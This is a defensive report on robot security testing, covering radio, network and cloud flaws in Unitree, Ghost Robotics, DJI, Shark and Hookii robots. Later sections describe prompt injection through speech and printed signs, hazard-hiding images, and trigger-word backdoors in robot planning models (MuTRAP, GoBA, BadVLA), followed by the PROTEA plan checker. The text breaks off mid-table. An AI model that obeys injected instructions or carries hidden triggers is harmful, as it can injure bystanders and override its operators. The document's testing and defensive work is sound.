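| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU |
| Firmware listed as affected | Up to 1.4.4 (G1, H1) and 1.1.8 (Go2, B2) | Up to 1.5.2 |
| Severity score | 7.3 (CVSS version 3) | 7.7 for the Bluetooth route, 8.7 for the local network (version 4) |
| Maker's response | Flaws still open after months of contact attempts | Cloud fix before publication, then a bounty and new firmware |
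| Status in early December 2026 | Unitree announced fixes; older firmware remains vulnerable | Cloud service fixed; firmware 1.5.5.0 available, with no independent check |

The firmware versions given for UniPwn come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*. For UniBLEed, the upper version limit is more certain than the lower one. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Nobody has confirmed whether they affect the standard G1 or Unitree's other models, although some coverage says the attack works on any G1.

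VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth flaw the highest scores for damage to the robot and none for damage to anything beyond it. This is odd, because Laflamme had used one hacked robot to attack another, and a hijacked humanoid can injure a bystander. An owner who rescores the flaw for a real building should include both risks.

### Would the attack spread through a building?

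The UniPwn researchers called their attack wormable and warned that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and build a network of hijacked machines. Laflamme also called UniBLEed wormable. Some caution about the term is reasonable, and Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), an item in a Bluetooth newsletter, puts it in quotation marks.

Laflamme tested the spread on two G1s in one room. The test shows that a hacked G1 has the radio, computing power and software to attack another without a person guiding it. But a worm also has to spread from each robot it infects, and a test with two robots allows only one hop. A more convincing test would use at least three robots, with the third outside the first one's radio range, so that the attack could reach it only through the second.

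A test with two robots in one room also can't show how well the attack works through walls, across different firmware versions or with dozens of radios at once. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly argues that UniPwn's spread would depend on how owners configure, update and run their robots. The GEEKCon demonstration is some evidence that robots can infect each other, but not that they can do so in a working building.

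A rough calculation shows what the owner of a larger fleet would need to know. Early in an outbreak, the average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect is:

new infections = robots in range × share still vulnerable × chance of success before someone intervenes

An attack tends to grow if each infected robot infects more than one other on average, and to die out if it infects fewer than one. Suppose a building has 30 robots, each has about 8 others in range as it works, and half of the attacks succeed. If no robots are updated, each infected robot infects about 4 others. If the owner updates four-fifths of the fleet, that number falls to about 0.8 and the outbreak probably dies out.

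At night, however, all 30 robots may stand in the same charging area. Each then has 29 others in range, and the result rises to 2.9 even though the owner has updated most of the fleet. Only six robots are still vulnerable, so the attack would soon run out of targets, but it could reach most of those six. All these figures are assumptions, but a tester can replace two of them by counting the robots within range at the chargers and reading their firmware versions.

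The two attacks also need different things to spread. UniPwn relied on a key that the robots already shared, so an infected robot could attack the next one without an internet connection, and stopping it requires updating every robot. UniBLEed needed a new key from Unitree's cloud for each target. Adding the ownership check therefore stopped the spread that Laflamme had demonstrated, and Unitree didn't have to update any robots.

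That fix leaves gaps in a building with one owner. The cloud route still works for an attacker who controls an account linked to the target robot, and a company may well link its whole fleet to one account. If a criminal steals that login, the ownership check will approve every request. An attacker may also still be able to use keys collected before July. Fleet owners therefore need the new firmware even though the original demonstration no longer works.

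### Local Wi-Fi and app sessions: the Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Its maker, Ghost Robotics, is American, which matters for the later question of whether banning foreign robots makes a site safer.

The public record of its flaws begins with three that Akaoma's *ghostrobotics CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* dates to 22 October 2025. They included a control link without authentication and Wi-Fi credentials stored in the operator's app. In July 2026 INCIBE published three more, which Spanish researchers had found in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Modern Robotics describes them:

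- **CVE-2026-12989** let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page and control system without a login. They could watch through the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop.
- **CVE-2026-12990** let someone with a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing.
- **CVE-2026-12991** let an attacker on the local network, positioned between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

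The first is a clear failure of the Wi-Fi check. The designers seem to have relied on the Wi-Fi password alone to protect the robot, so anyone who gets past it has the same powers as the operator. The password gives little protection if the app still contains usable Wi-Fi credentials, as it did in 2025, so a tester should look for them before counting the password as a defense.

The other two flaws are failures of the app-session check. A tester using one phone and one robot could easily miss them, because they appear only when a second phone joins or something interrupts the first phone's connection. A guard whose patrol robot stops responding may blame poor reception, so the robot should alert the operator when someone else has taken control.

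The emergency stop is harder to secure because it should work immediately for anyone, without a login. But if anyone can send a stop command over Wi-Fi, an intruder can easily disable a patrol. A large button on the robot's body solves most of this problem, since anyone standing beside the robot can press it. The wireless stop can then require authentication, as long as the operator's controller logs in before the robot starts to move.

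Ghost Robotics does not appear to have fixed the 2026 flaws. In early December, Modern Robotics still quoted INCIBE's advisory that "no solution has been reported at this time". The status of the 2025 flaws is unclear, so an owner should ask Ghost Robotics for a written answer on all six flaws. Until then, the owner should assume that anyone who can join the Vision 60's Wi-Fi can drive the robot.

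The tester's report should list the services that nobody in the building needs, so that the owner can switch them off where possible. For example, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*, an attacker could use the flaw in Universal Robots' arms that scored 9.8 only if the arm's remote dashboard was on and reachable over the network. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 of the arm's software, but a factory that never uses the dashboard could have avoided the problem by switching it off, without waiting for the update.

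### Internal messages: the Go2

The last check tests what an intruder can do after reaching the messages that the robot's own programs exchange. On Unitree's Go2 robot dog, an intruder could gain root access. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that he and another researcher, Ruikai, found the flaw two days after receiving a Go2 on 24 October 2025.

The Go2 lets owners program it, and the part of the control stack behind this feature accepted DDS messages without authentication. Anyone on the network could therefore make the robot run a program of their choice as root (CVE-2026-27509). The researchers tied their program to a button on the handheld controller, which made their access persistent. After finding a flaw like this, a tester should reinstall the robot's software, because rebooting may not remove what an intruder left behind.

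Unitree's security team asked the researchers to try a newer release, V1.1.11. The attack no longer worked, because that release hid the message topics they had used. On the same day they found another way to reach the faulty component, by altering data that the phone app stored. Hiding a topic should therefore not count as a pass. The component has to check who sent an instruction and whether that sender is allowed to give it, however it arrives.

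Unitree reproduced the DDS flaw within two weeks of the first report and told the researchers that V1.1.13, released in February 2026, included patches. But Laflamme expects the EDU version to stay vulnerable "due to the nature and requirements of that offering". This is probably because universities buy it to send it their own commands, which an open message system makes easy. Authentication could keep attackers out and still let universities do this, but only if Unitree built it in and customers accepted the extra work. For now, a university with a Go2 EDU should assume that anyone on the robot's network can take it over.

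During the disclosure, the researchers gave Unitree their technical report through a private link. About a week later, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link publicly on X. Laflamme thinks the post was an honest mistake but says that researcher should never have had the link. Someone had passed it on while the flaw was still unfixed. An owner whose tester finds a serious flaw should isolate the robot before reporting it, since the details may reach people outside the maker's security team.

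### How typical are these robots?

These cases involve robots from only three makers, and researchers may have chosen those robots because they expected to find flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community's database is broader, and attackers could exploit 79.1% of its 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby.

That figure is less informative about robots than it seems, because Modern Robotics reports that only 255 of the records are specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of those (65.5%) over a network without logging in and without any action by the user. The missing logins on the Go2 and the Vision 60 are therefore not unusual among published robot flaws.

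Modern Robotics does not explain how the community selected the records, so it is hard to know how far the percentages apply to robots in general. The database contains only published flaws, which skews it towards products that researchers can afford and want to examine, and leaves out robots that nobody has tested. It also counts flaws rather than machines, and UniPwn alone received four CVE numbers. The community built the database with VicOne, a firm that sells robot security and has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Before the DEF CON conference in August, VicOne said it had tracked "more than 20" public incidents and flaw disclosures in AI-driven machines over 18 months. The gap between that number and 1,134 suggests that the total depends heavily on what counts as a record.

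The community found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. For the other 128, the makers may have done nothing, or they may have fixed the flaw without telling anyone. Robot makers often make this hard to check. For example, when The Hacker News covered UniBLEed, it could not find any guidance from Unitree that named a fixed version.

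Some of the gap with AI software is probably real. Much AI software is open source, so outsiders can read a fix the day it appears, and installing it rarely means taking a heavy machine out of service. The community also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proved that those attacks work.

Whether a fix is unconfirmed or missing, the owner should start by installing the latest firmware, repeating the check that the robot failed, and keeping the robot away from other networks until it passes.

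## Testing the cloud service that reaches the whole fleet

Keeping a robot off the office network doesn't protect it from commands that arrive through the maker's cloud service. One mistake in that service can expose every robot that connects to it.

A router normally blocks connections from outside, so the robot opens a connection to the maker's server and keeps it open. The owner's phone app connects to the same server, which passes messages between the two. *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* (Sims, 2026) notes that remote control of home devices almost always works this way. The server runs a message broker, a program that sorts messages by topic, much as ROS 2 does inside a robot. The robot sends its status on one topic and receives commands on another. Many makers use the MQTT messaging standard for this.

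The broker must check who is connecting (authentication) and what they may read and send (authorisation). A robot proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a token or a digital certificate. The broker should then limit that robot to its own topics, and limit each customer to the robots they own.

Some makers put the same credential in every robot, so a copy taken from one gives access to the rest. Others give each robot its own credential but let that credential reach all the others. Unitree made a similar mistake when its cloud decrypted G1 keys for customers who didn't own the robots. Encrypting the connection solves neither problem, because the attacker has logged in as a legitimate robot or customer.

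### An AI agent and 267 lawnmowers

In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published tests of three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. An AI agent called CAI did much of the testing. The researchers gave it access to each robot and the product's name, but no technical documents. It helped them find 38 flaws, 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner.

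The lawnmower had the worst cloud flaws. A debugging service on the local network gave root access without a password. On the mower, the agent found the login that the whole fleet shared for Hookii's message broker. Hookii had also left the broker's default administrator password in place. The agent used it to list 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The researchers do not report moving a stranger's mower.

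The broker's records also showed that an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. It could have belonged to a contractor, another researcher or an intruder. The mower's owner could not have known about the connection.

The exoskeleton's cloud service didn't check whether the person making a request owned the device, so anyone who gave it a device's ID could get the owner's email address and usage history. The ID was easy to work out from the exoskeleton's Bluetooth signal, so someone standing near a wearer could identify them. HOBOT's window cleaner used Gizwits, a cloud platform that serves many companies. A request made with HOBOT's credentials once returned technical details of another company's air conditioner. The team couldn't reproduce this, but a flaw in a shared platform could affect more than one maker's products.

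Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the total assessment time at about 7 hours, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Each robot's assessment was 3 to 5 times shorter. These are rough figures, and the paper says they are not controlled measurements. The only human test it describes was on the exoskeleton, where an independent team got similar results in about five hours. Most of the authors work for or with Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and benefits if the tool looks fast.

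Human operators also guided the agent's assessments and intervened for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud systems, so the paper's word "autonomously" overstates the agent's independence. The total of 38 is also generous, because it includes two findings about data protection, a debugging port that the team assumed, without checking, was unlocked, and two exoskeleton flaws found by reading code and never tested with a working attack.

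The paper also acknowledges that three robots can't represent the whole market, that laboratory conditions may differ from real use, and that CAI may work less well on other designs. The study did not test whether an intruder could keep access for a long time. It is stronger evidence that these robots were badly protected than that AI has transformed robot hacking, since a competent person would also have tried the default password.

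The team did not request CVE numbers for any of the flaws, and Hypershell declined to accept vulnerability reports. An owner who searches only the public CVE list would not find the flaws.

### DJI Romo: thousands of homes behind one token

An accidental hack provides better evidence that AI lowers the skill required. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the token that proved he owned his robot, and the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries.

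A journalist from The Verge watched Azdoufal demonstrate part of this access. According to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's article, his laptop listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes. The journalist gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, and he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left. Within minutes, he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

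The evidence that Azdoufal could control strangers' robots is weaker. He said he had tested remote control and live video with a friend, but DJI had blocked both before the demonstration. The journalist did see him open his own robot's camera without its PIN. DJI accepted that the flaw could in theory have let someone watch live video, but said actual cases were "extremely rare" and nearly all involved researchers testing their own devices.

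DJI says an internal review found the flaw in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released patches on 8 and 10 February. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later the journalist watched thousands of robots appear on a map. DJI later explained that the first patch had not reached all its servers. A tester who retests a cloud service only once could reach a server that already has the fix, so it is worth repeating the check over several days and in every region where the owner has robots.

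DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000.

The safest design for many homes is a robot that can work without the cloud. In October DJI added a local data mode to the Romo 2. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that the vacuum can still work offline.

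### Shark: hundreds of thousands of replies

Shark's vacuums had the same kind of flaw on a much larger scale. Each robot had a certificate for SharkNinja's cloud service, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) explains that some certificates allowed their holder to send messages to any Shark device in the same AWS region. The vacuums also ran commands from the cloud with root access. An attacker who took one of those certificates from a vacuum could therefore run programs on other people's vacuums, watch through their cameras and read their Wi-Fi passwords.

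A researcher using the name tokay0 tested this on vacuums he had bought. With a certificate from one model, he gained control of another and watched its camera feed as it drove around. He then monitored one AWS region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 gave replies linked to the command feature. The replies suggest that those vacuums would have run an attacker's command, but he tested and took over only his own.

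The true number could be higher, since he watched only one region and some vacuums may have been offline. He wrote that it was "difficult to estimate the exact number", according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. It was even harder to tell how many had certificates that an attacker could use against other vacuums.

A test of one robot could easily have missed the flaw. The newer vacuum's certificate had the correct restrictions, so a tester who tried and failed to use it against other robots might have approved the product. But that vacuum still obeyed commands from a robot with an older certificate. The tester needs to check both whether a robot's credential gives access to other robots and whether their credentials give access to that robot.

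SharkNinja had the details on 11 March and fixed the flaw on 20 July, a week after tokay0 published it. During that week, owners could protect themselves only by disconnecting the vacuum from Wi-Fi, which meant losing the app, schedules and maps. The flaw had no CVE number when he published it, so a company that tracks its equipment by CVE would not have received an alert. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). There is no public evidence that criminals used it.

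SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers, and owners didn't have to install anything. The command feature may therefore still be in the vacuums. If so, a stolen certificate no longer lets strangers reach it, but SharkNinja still can, and so could anyone who broke into its cloud account.

### How far the attacks could reach

| Case | Robots within reach | Demonstrated | Exposure without demonstrated control |
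|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 over Bluetooth | Those in radio range | Laflamme used one hacked G1 to take over another in the same room | Other vulnerable G1s nearby |
| Hookii lawnmower | 267 connected at the time | Root access to the test mower, and the ability to send commands to any of the 267 | The team does not report moving strangers' mowers |
| DJI Romo | About 7,000 | Data from thousands of robots and a floor plan of one journalist's home; remote control only by Azdoufal's account | Live video and control of the other robots |
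| Shark vacuums | 673,816 gave a reply linked to the command feature | Root access to a second vacuum that the researcher owned | All the other vacuums that replied |

No attacker is known to have controlled a whole fleet in any of these cases. The lawnmower test comes closest, because the team confirmed that it could send commands to all 267 robots.

The differences in scale reflect the number of robots each maker had online more than the attackers' skill. Hookii's lawnmower arguably had the worst security of the three, but the company had fewer robots online. With a flaw like this, an attacker can reach more robots as the maker sells more, even if the software never changes. US officials cited mass access to home robots when they restricted foreign models, but SharkNinja is American.

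### Checking the cloud with two robots

For this part, the tester also needs the maker's written permission or a bug bounty programme that covers the cloud. Two robots and two customer accounts, all belonging to the owner, are enough for the main checks:

- **Credentials.** Each robot should have its own. If both contain the same one, the whole fleet may share it.
- **Accounts.** The first account should get nothing about the second robot, even if the tester knows its serial number.
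- **Robots.** The first robot's credential should not be able to read the second robot's messages or send it a harmless command. The tester should then swap the robots and repeat the check, preferably with an old model and a new one.
- **Transfers.** When one robot moves to the other account, the first account should lose access immediately.

Azdoufal and tokay0 received messages from strangers' devices, which showed them how many robots were exposed. A hired tester should not do this. If one robot can reach another it shouldn't, the owner already knows enough to stop using the service. Collecting data from other people's homes adds legal risk.

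Some makers will refuse to allow testing, but the owner can still ask them in writing whether every robot has its own credential and whether the cloud limits that credential to one robot. A maker that uses AWS can answer the second question quickly, because Amazon has an automatic audit that looks for the overly broad permissions found in Shark's certificates and rates them as critical. A buyer of 200 robots can reasonably ask to see the audit result.

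Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security firm Finite State, warns against testing the robot's software and the cloud separately (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Shark's flaw combined weak protection of the certificate on the robot, broad permissions in the cloud and the command feature. Reported separately, each could have looked like a moderate problem.

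### When the maker is the attacker

These checks show whether the cloud service stops customers from accessing each other's robots. They don't limit the maker, which runs the service and can usually send commands to any robot without exploiting a flaw. A dishonest employee of the maker or an intruder in its systems could do the same.

Storing the data in another country helps less than buyers may expect. DJI said data from Romos was on servers in the United States, but Azdoufal reached it from Barcelona. Kevin Finisterre, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, told The Verge that a US server would not stop DJI's employees in China from accessing the data. Buyers should ask who can log in as well as where the server is.

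#### What the G1 sends out

Unitree's G1 shows how hard it is to find out what a maker receives. In their 2025 companion to the G1 teardown, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after any interruption. Every five minutes, it sent reports on its battery, its orientation, the force and temperature of every joint, and which programs were running.

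The researchers call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but they could not confirm that sound or video left it. They found software for streaming the camera's video to the cloud, which shows that the robot could send recordings. They captured the reports for only ten minutes, long enough for two or three.

The paper's figures don't settle the question. The reports were about 4.6 kilobytes each and totaled roughly 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for video. But the paper also gives a data rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. At that rate, the robot would send about 39 megabytes in five minutes, more than 8,000 times the size of one report. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The rate may have been a brief peak, or the robot may have sent something else that the researchers did not decode.

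In its public reply of 29 September 2025, quoted by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, Unitree acknowledged "network-related issues" but did not explain what data the G1 sends.

Without breaking the encryption, an owner can record how much data the robot sends, and where it sends it, for at least several days. During that time, the owner can alternate between keeping the robot in a dark, silent room and in one where people are moving and talking. If the robot sends much more data in the busy room, it may be transmitting recordings. A similar amount in both rooms doesn't rule this out, because the robot could store recordings and send them later. The owner should also check for a mobile data connection. Hookii's lawnmower had one that its owner could not switch off, and a recording of the Wi-Fi traffic would have missed everything sent over it.

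#### The remote-access service in the Go1

The evidence of access is much stronger for Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. Finisterre and Andreas Makris found that it contained a remote-access service called CloudSail, which started whenever the robot did. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by the security group AHA!, Unitree had not documented the service or asked owners to agree to it. Anyone with the right key could take complete control of the robot and use it to enter the network it was connected to. CyberInsider reports that all three versions of the Go1 came with the service, including the Edu version aimed at research institutions.

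AHA! tentatively gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.1, a medium rating. The score is low partly because an attacker needs a privileged key, which is an obstacle for a stranger but not for the maker, which already has one. CVSS can therefore understate the severity of a flaw for an owner whose threat model treats the maker as the attacker.

The US congressman John Moolenaar called the service "intentional", according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree denied this in a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, saying that hackers had illegally obtained the key, which an outside cloud provider managed. It called the problem a vulnerability rather than a backdoor because it had not hidden the service or meant to spy. According to Unitree, the service let customers control their robots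 remotely, and anyone who logged in to the robot with the default password could see its files. The company also said that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, and that Unitree's newer robots had never used the service.

Some of this is persuasive. A spy would probably choose something less conspicuous than a commercial remote-access product with its files in plain view. Unitree's claim that the Go1 was offline by default is also consistent with AHA!'s finding that CloudSail started automatically, because the program could do little without an internet connection. But a service the manual doesn't mention is hidden from most buyers, even if an expert can find it. Unitree also blamed the provider for the loss of the key, although Unitree chose the provider and put the service in the robot.

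The public evidence shows that Unitree, and outsiders with the key, could have controlled connected Go1s. It does not show that Unitree used the service to spy. Makris has asked whether the company's flaws are deliberate or due to sloppy work, and considers both "equally bad". That is roughly right for an owner deciding whether to connect the robot today, because the access is the same either way.

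The maker's intent matters more when the owner decides whether to trust the repair. Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later. AHA! still advised owners to disable the program on the robot, since a new key could open it again. An update can fix a careless maker's mistake, but a hostile maker can use it to add another way in. Signing the update would not prevent that, because the signature proves only that the update came from the maker.

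## Testing the AI models that choose the robot's actions

A robot maker can unknowingly sign and ship a harmful AI model, because the model often comes from another company. Once the robot is working, a stranger may be able to redirect it by speaking near it or holding up a sign. Neither attack requires breaking into the robot's systems, so a robot can pass every radio, network and cloud check and still be easy to hijack.

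Ordinary control software has separate inputs for commands and sensor readings, so a camera image can't become a command. But an AI planner decides what to do next from the owner's request, the sounds in the room and the text on a poster all together, and nothing reliably shows that the poster's text didn't come from the owner. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes how a model can take text on a sign or another object as an instruction. Newer models also take fewer steps between seeing and acting. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that model watches continuous video and can call any function the robot's developer has defined.

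An attacker can also tamper with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, points out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models. They may use one trained by an outside firm that has expertise in kitchens or warehouses, or the computers needed for training. Someone at that firm could alter the robot's behaviour without going near the robot.

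### Prompt injection: commands from the surroundings

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in what an AI model hears, reads or sees so that the model treats them as commands. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 used it to make a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team attacked only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing a login or changing the firmware. Two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model chose the robot's actions.

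In one test, people spoke certain phrases near the robot, and the team compared its behaviour before, during and after. In another, the robot's camera scanned a printed code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour then changed noticeably. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible but does not show how often it works.

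BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules. It may start treating the attacker as its operator. Or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret the real operator's later commands because of what it heard earlier. The third failure is the most important to plan for. An operator who sees a robot misbehaving will probably shout "stop", and the same model will process that command, so the robot needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the model.

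The team also examined the Go2's firmware and found a function whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A hijacked planner can only use the functions available to it, so a tester should ask for the full list. The owner can then have the maker remove functions the job doesn't need, such as jumping for a patrol robot, and any that let the planner turn off obstacle avoidance.

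Prompt injection can also give an attacker control of the robot's computer, which is worse than making the robot do the wrong task. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao described injecting instructions into the AI agent on a Unitree robot and gaining root access to its computer. The agent evidently had access to far more of the system than it needed for conversation. Running it under an account with few privileges wouldn't prevent the injection, but it would keep an attacker from gaining full control of the machine just by speaking to it.

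Four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed printed sheets in view of a robot arm's camera and ran 5,670 trials on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes four kinds of sheet: ordinary signs, redefinitions of the task, messages presented as coming from someone in authority, and direct contradictions of the operator. Success rates varied by model and were high for some of the false-authority and contradiction sheets. A tester should therefore include a sheet that appears to come from the site's own management. Testers should also repeat the test when the model is replaced, since results for one model may not apply to another.

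Researchers have repeatedly bypassed language models' refusals on robots, so an owner shouldn't count a planner's willingness to refuse as a safety measure.

A better defence is for the robot to accept new tasks only from an operator who has logged in, and to treat everything else it hears or reads as information about the room. Surve and colleagues similarly recommend tying what people may ask of a robot to an authenticated session and adding hard limits at the control level. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the planner still has to read the sign and may be influenced by it. Requiring a login is also impractical in places where strangers are supposed to give instructions, such as a hotel lobby. There the owner can keep a short list of tasks open to anyone and require a login for the rest.

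Surve and colleagues found that attacks on the channel between people and robots were well documented, but practical, validated defences were scarce. Defences for individual sensors were more developed.

### Images that hide the danger

An attacker can also change what the robot appears to see without changing its instructions. An American firm that evaluates robot safety tested this on five leading models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Each model controlled two robot arms using images from three low-resolution cameras. According to Arab48, the firm gave the models five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and serving bleach as a drink.

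Each model attempted each task 12 times with the true images, 12 times with blurred ones and 12 times with images that AI had altered to hide the hazard. In the altered versions, the doll looked like an apple and the toaster like a pot. That makes 900 trials, 300 for each type of image.

| What the model saw | Trials in which it attempted the dangerous task |
|---|---|
| True images | 27% |
| Blurred images, as from a dirty lens | About 88% |
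| Altered images that hid the hazard | 97% |

The 97% result is the least surprising of the three, because a person who saw only an apple would cut it too. It mainly shows that the model cannot independently verify that the picture is real. To exploit this, an attacker has to interfere with the images between the camera and the model, for example by publishing false ones on an unprotected ROS 2 topic. Authenticating the robot's internal messages would block that route.

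The blurred images are more worrying, because an attacker could produce them just by smearing grease on the lens, and ordinary dirt might have the same effect without an attacker. The 27% is arguably even worse, since those models had a clear view of the hazard.

The models in this test were general-purpose, but researchers have also attacked vision-language-action models, misleading them with specially designed patches placed in the camera's view. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) note in *MuTRAP* that attackers often have to redesign this kind of attack for each new instruction. This need to redesign helps protect a household robot, which gets a different request every few minutes, more than a factory arm that repeats one task all day.

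Defences against these attacks check the camera image before the model acts on it. A robot can measure blur and refuse to handle knives, chemicals or electrical equipment until someone cleans the lens. It can compare the image with data from a depth sensor or laser scanner, which can help distinguish a doll from an apple by shape. It can also check whether the model identifies the same object as a toaster in one frame and a pot in the next. Surve and colleagues found research support for combining sensors and for checks over time, but researchers usually tested these defences against one attack at a time. An attacker who controls the robot's internal messages could also falsify the depth data.

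An owner can test part of this in an afternoon by putting a smeared transparent film over the robot's camera lens and giving it a harmless task that involves a dummy hazard. The robot passes if it stops and asks for help.

### Model backdoors: the trigger word and the model hand

A model backdoor is trained-in behaviour that an AI model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The clearest robot example is MuTRAP, an attack that Rakin's group at Binghamton presented in autumn 2026 at IROS, a major robotics conference.

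The attack exploits a common way of adapting AI to robots. The robot's maker leaves a large general model unchanged on a server and trains a small add-on for a particular job, such as kitchen work. The add-on is a set of numbers that accompanies every request and steers the general model towards suitable plans. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the robot or the general model, but either supplies the training data for the add-on or does the training. The attacker includes training examples that pair a trigger word with a harmful plan, and the add-on learns this connection along with its normal work.

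In the demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base received a request to serve an apple. When the request included the trigger word, the robot's plan began normally, with the apple on the cutting board, but then directed a toy knife to a toy hand beside it. Patel (2026) notes in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the trigger has no effect unless someone has compromised the robot's model.

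The measured results come from written plans, on which the attack scored between 97.3% and 100% across seven models. The score gives partial credit for each of the harmful plan's three steps (find the knife, pick it up, cut the hand), so a plan that stopped after picking up the knife would still score two thirds. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because even for the lowest-scoring model, at least about 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

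Without the trigger, the compromised models produced almost no harmful steps. Al Nahian and colleagues also ran ordinary plans for six household tasks in a simulator, using five of the models. Each model's average success rate was slightly higher after the attack, rising from 53.2% to 56.8% for one of them. The improvement is probably noise, but a buyer using a normal acceptance test to choose between a clean and a compromised model could easily have picked the compromised one.

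Trying random words would probably expose a crude backdoor. When the researchers trained ten conventionally chosen triggers into a small model, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers chosen by the researchers' own method, the rate fell to 2.5%. At that rate, adding a random word to each of 200 ordinary requests would produce about five harmful plans on average. This test takes little effort and is worth running on any model from an outside supplier. A clean result would be weak reassurance, though, because the 2.5% comes from one old model, and a backdoor with fewer triggers may respond to other words less often.

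A backdoor's trigger can also be an everyday object. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* describes a 2025 attack called GoBA, in which objects such as a coffee mug triggered backdoors in vision-language-action models with up to 97% success. Another 2025 study, BadVLA, found that a backdoor survived further training, so a robot maker can't assume that adapting a downloaded model to its own robot will remove a backdoor.

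A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before signing, so the buyer has to ask who trained each part of the model, including small add-ons, and where the training data came from. If the supplier can't answer, the buyer should reject the model or assume some of its plans may be hostile and check every plan before the robot moves.

### PROTEA: checking the plan before the robot moves

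The Binghamton group built such a checker in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). A second language model judges the planned actions using a description of the room that lists the objects, their properties and how they relate to each other.

PROTEA works through the plan one action at a time:

1. It removes objects from the description that have nothing to do with the plan.
2. The judge looks at the next action, the current state of the room and the actions so far, and decides whether the action is malicious.
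3. If it is, the robot halts. If not, the model updates the description to show what the action would change, and the judge moves on to the next one.

The judge needs the earlier steps because a harmful plan can consist of actions that each look harmless. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and throws the box away a few steps later. An attacker can put unrelated chores between the two actions to make the connection harder to notice.

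To test the checker, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, into 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a much simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan once and gives a verdict.

| Judge | Harmful plans detected: one reading | Harmful plans detected: PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: one reading | Alarms that were correct: PROTEA |
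|---|---|---|---|---|
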